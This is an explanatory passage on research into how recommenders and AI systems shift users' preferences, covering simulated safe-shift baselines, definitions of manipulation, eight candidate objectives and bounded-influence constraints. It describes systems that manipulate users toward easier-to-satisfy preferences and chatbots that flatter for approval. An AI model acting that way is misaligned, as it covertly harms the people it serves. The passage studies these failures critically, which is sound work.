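Nobody can observe u_t directly. A company has records only of which videos it showed each user and which she picked. The researchers therefore assume that the more a user values a video, the more likely she is to pick it. They train a neural network to estimate her preferences from her past choices. They can't check its estimates against her true preferences, so they adjust the network until its estimates, combined with the assumed rule, predict which videos users picked next.

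They can then use the network to simulate a recommender that the company hasn't released. Starting from a user's real history, the network estimates what she wants now. The new recommender offers a list of videos, and the simulation picks one she might choose. It adds this pick to her history as if she had made it, and the process repeats. Many runs give a range of ways her preferences could develop.

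Finally, the researchers compare these predictions with what they call safe shifts, which are changes they trust not to be especially worrying. The simplest safe shift is no change, meaning the user keeps her initial preferences. The researchers call this proposal "very crude", since people's preferences often change without any interference, so they also use natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she could see everything available and had full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers substitute the drift they would expect if a recommender chose its lists at random.

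### The distance from a safe shift

To measure how far the predicted preferences are from the safe ones, Carroll and colleagues score the same videos by both:

D = sum over t of the average of [x_t·u_t(induced) − x_t·u_t(safe)].

Here, x_t is the video the user picks at time t when using the new recommender. The induced preferences are the ones she develops while using that recommender, and the average is over the videos she might pick.

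Suppose she picks a video x = (1, 0). Her induced preferences are (0.9, 0.1), and her safe ones would be (0.4, 0.6). The video is worth 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 to her now and would be worth 0.4 under her safe preferences, so this step adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the distance.

This calculation compares two sets of preferences for the same life, whereas our score for Mira's year compared two lives using the same preferences. Mira's life with the feed scores 6 by her later preferences and 3 by her initial ones, so its distance from her initial preferences is 3, if the two scores share a scale. This distance measures how much of the feed's apparent value depends on its having changed her. To measure the harm to her, we would also need a score for the life she would have led without the feed.

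D can also be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. If the same user next picks the video (0, 1), and neither set of preferences has changed, that step contributes 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The two steps then sum to zero, even though her preferences differed from the safe ones throughout. The researchers say that other measures could easily replace theirs. One that ignored the sign of each difference would avoid this problem.

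### What happened to simulated users

To test the method, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they simulated the users. The simulated users all began with similar preferences and tended to adopt preferences they expected future recommendations to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences.

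They compared a short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, with one that planned over many choices. They also trained a penalised version of each, whose reward was the sum of three scores for the videos users picked: one based on users' current preferences, one on their initial preferences, and one on the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The table gives average scores over ten choices. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

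| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its videos were worthless by users' initial preferences. Its distance from those preferences was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57. For the penalised version, the distance was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so the videos would have suited users slightly better if their preferences hadn't changed.

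The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not accept it.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company would have. When the researchers trained and evaluated the long-term recommenders using only the neural network's estimates, the penalised version still scored higher. But the estimated total for the unpenalised version, which was more manipulative, was 7.17, over twice its true total of 3.36. The estimate for the penalised version was much closer, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52.

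The experiment shows that the method can work when a recommender has an incentive to change people's preferences and the researchers know roughly how people choose. It doesn't show how often real recommenders change preferences, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward doing so. With real users, the preferences the network infers from clicks may also be the wrong ones. Lerman points out that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, especially when people have too much to look at, so systems that learn from behaviour tend to learn those reactions. A "safe" baseline inferred from the same clicks could therefore just reflect the user's earlier impulses.

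### Whether a random feed is neutral

Using a random feed as the baseline assumes that it represents having no recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues later questioned this in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), asking whether having no recommender means random recommendations, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Mira's preferences could develop differently in each case, and the method would then give four different distances for the same feed.

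A random feed can also favor some topics over others, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. If most videos on a platform were about dieting, a random feed would show mostly dieting videos. In the 2022 simulation, users' preferences drifted with the random feed too, in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them.

On a real platform, the mix of videos also depends on earlier recommendations, because people make more of what the platform has promoted. A random feed removes the recommender's current choices, but not the effect of its past choices on which videos are available. Existing users' initial preferences have the same weakness as a baseline, since the platform may have been shaping them for years.

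Even if researchers knew exactly how someone would have changed without a recommender, that change might not be good. Carroll and colleagues ask what we should think if people would naturally have become more polarised. In Mira's case, losing her friend might have led her to give up on friendship. If a feed kept her interested in friendship by suggesting local groups, the method would penalise the feed for moving her away from her natural preferences.

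The 2022 paper partly allows for this. Its list of safe shifts isn't meant to be complete, and a large distance from those shifts is a reason to investigate a recommender, not proof that it does harm. This seems a sensible way to screen new systems, but a recommender can pass the screen by leaving people on a path that was already bad for them.

### Permissible change and manipulation

How far a preference has moved from a baseline doesn't show whether the change was acceptable, since a large change can be welcome and a small one manipulative. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They think researchers should consult people's meta-preferences, the higher-order preferences discussed earlier, and their preferences about how their preferences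 form.

Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that changing someone's preferences subliminally interferes with her autonomy because she can't correctly understand why she has the new preference. On this view, it is acceptable for preferences to change through learning or deliberate character planning, but not through manipulation or induced addiction.

In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider four features that a definition of manipulation by an AI system might include.

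- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were planning to bring about the influence, and doesn't stumble on it by chance.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

They don't settle on a definition of manipulation, but they think covertness is probably necessary. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree.

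Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation, so that they don't have to judge harm. But then a program that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding would be manipulating them, even though they use it for that purpose. A baseline helps to identify manipulation if harm is part of the definition. It doesn't help to detect covertness, because two systems could change people by the same amount when only one hides what it is doing.

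Asking users beforehand which changes they would welcome, as we considered doing with Mira, comes closer to drawing the distinction that Franklin and colleagues want. But as Carroll and colleagues note, a platform has a conflict of interest when its users say they want to spend less time on it.

### When the reward function changes

The 2022 method adds a penalty to an ordinary measure of engagement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask the more basic question of what an AI system should maximise when it can change the preferences people use to judge it.

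Researchers often describe a decision problem by listing the possible situations, the available actions, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. They add a reward function, which scores each action, and look for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The usual model has one fixed reward function. In the 2024 paper's dynamic-reward model, a person has a different reward function in each cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move her from one state to another.

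In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them and scores being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown another at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. A mathematically identical example in the paper scores doing nothing at 10 by the original preferences, so over three steps we get these totals:

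| Preferences used for scoring | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Those he has at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores over three steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because his enthusiasm in two steps outweighs his dislike in one. Over only two steps, it would leave him alone, since showing him conspiracies would give −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing would give 20.

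Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original preferences favour never showing him conspiracies, while his later preferences favour always showing them. Philosophers have argued for both earlier and later preferences, and the model doesn't specify which to use.

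It may not be possible to choose from the scores alone. In an example with the same scores as Bob's, Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores being urged at −100. After exercising, she feels energetic and scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to urge Diana to exercise but the other system to leave Bob alone. Because the scores are the same, no rule based only on them can give both answers. To distinguish the cases, we need further information, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are false or whether Diana asked for a trainer who would ignore her excuses.

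The paper uses a do-nothing baseline to define influence. A system's policy influences a person if her reward functions develop differently under it than they would have if the system had always done nothing. The researchers acknowledge that it is often hard to say what doing nothing would be in practice.

### Eight things a system could maximise

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

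| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score of each step by the person's preferences at that step | Gives a reason to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The score of every step by her preferences at the end | Permits any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The score of every step by her preferences at the start | Can lock her into those preferences, or make her unhappy once they have changed |
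| Natural-shifts reward | The score of each step by the preferences she would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Gives up on improving her natural preferences, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only through policies that let her preferences develop as they would have if it had done nothing | Often permits little except doing nothing |
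| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone, by her present preferences | Makes the system less capable, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Privileged reward | The score of every step by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose the set, and can move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Improvements over doing nothing that no reward function she could have counts as a loss | Often permits only doing nothing |

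Some common ways of training AI systems resemble objectives near the top of the table. A recommender that maximises clicks over time comes close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Many chatbots learn from people's comparisons of finished replies, which is closer to maximising final reward. A system maximising final reward would do best to influence Bob even if it could act only once, because he would approve afterwards. The researchers think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

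Using initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will push him back toward those beliefs if he changes his mind for some other reason. The paper also describes Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought when a company records his preferences for a therapy chatbot. The chatbot could keep encouraging those patterns after he begins to doubt them.

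A system judged by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. The paper shows this with a version of Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should encourage him to become a poet and stay one, however unhappy this makes him.

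The same case counts against natural shifts, because influence can be harmful even when it gives people what they would have gone on wanting. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would keep his ambition, so his natural preferences also favour making him a poet. The 2024 paper lists the 2022 method as an example of this approach, so the objection applies to the researchers' own earlier proposal.

Making a system short-sighted is an imperfect solution too. It rules out influence that takes many steps, such as gradually getting someone addicted, but not clickbait, which works in a single step. Someone clicks on a misleading headline, finds the article disappointing, and trusts the recommendations less from then on. A short-sighted system doesn't account for this loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored recommenders that plan further ahead. But planning further ahead can also make influence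 a better strategy. The researchers prove this for cases with only two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the person's average real-time score could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

ParetoUD prevents a system from winning approval by changing the preferences of the person who judges it. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, and a policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could have. Bob's original preferences therefore still count after he has lost them. But doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies for either Bob or Diana, so the trainer would have to leave Diana on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else qualifies, designers might ask whether they should build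 the system at all.

These examples are very simple, and the researchers assume that they know all of a person's possible reward functions. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice. The researchers point out that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences, so a well-designed system might too.

### Limiting how far preferences can move

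ParetoUD is cautious because a single reward function can veto a change. A more permissive approach allows some influence but limits the amount. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They make a limit on influence one of several constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve people's wellbeing.

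For the constraint they call bounded influence, we compare a policy with a baseline policy. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t under the two policies. The new policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t,

where B is a limit on the total and δ is a limit at any one time. Suppose B is 6 and δ is 2, and researchers compare two feeds with the same baseline for four months.

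| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Exceeds the total limit |
| Feed B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Exceeds the limit at one time |

Feed A fails even though it causes no further change after the second month, because a lasting difference adds to the total every month. Anyone using this rule would have to set the limit B for a particular period. Otherwise, good advice could exceed the limit simply because someone remembered it for years.

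Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but the formula limits only how far preferences are from the baseline. A feed could move someone by 2 points in a day or over a month and satisfy the limit either way. To limit the speed, they would need to restrict how much Δ grows from one time to the next.

Comparing expected preferences can also hide a change. If a feed is equally likely to move a centrist 2 points left or right, her expected position stays the same and Δ is zero, although the feed is certain to make her more extreme. Researchers could detect this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes, not just the average.

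The paper leaves open the choice of baseline policy, the limits and the measure of distance. It suggests that minimal intervention may suit some contexts, while for an educational system the right comparison might be a human tutor. A good tutor may change a pupil's preferences a great deal, so a program that changed them much less could be far from that baseline. It adds that a baseline without intervention isn't enough when people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction.

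Other constraints in the paper address some of these gaps. One requires the person to largely endorse the outcome by her final preferences, and bounded influence makes it harder for a system to meet this requirement by changing those preferences. Another requires that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if the conspiracy theories are false and Diana is right that exercise makes her feel better.

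### Trying this with real people

Kanwal and Tran offer a formal sketch without experiments, and only simulations support the 2022 method. But a randomised trial can measure the kind of difference that bounded influence restricts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, we could treat the cold chatbot as the baseline policy. The 5.8-point difference in interest in AI companionship would then estimate Δ for one preference at the end of the month.

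A platform could test the 2022 method in a similar way. It could ask new users what they want from the service and from their evenings, then randomly assign each user to its usual recommender, a random feed or a newest-first feed. Before looking at the results, researchers would use the method to predict what each group would choose and how its preferences would change. They could check the predicted choices against people's clicks and the predicted preferences against surveys, and see how much the answer depended on which feed they had treated as neutral.

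Outside researchers would need a platform's cooperation to do this. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies keep most of their recommenders secret, and that a company that found evidence of manipulation would risk its reputation by publishing it.
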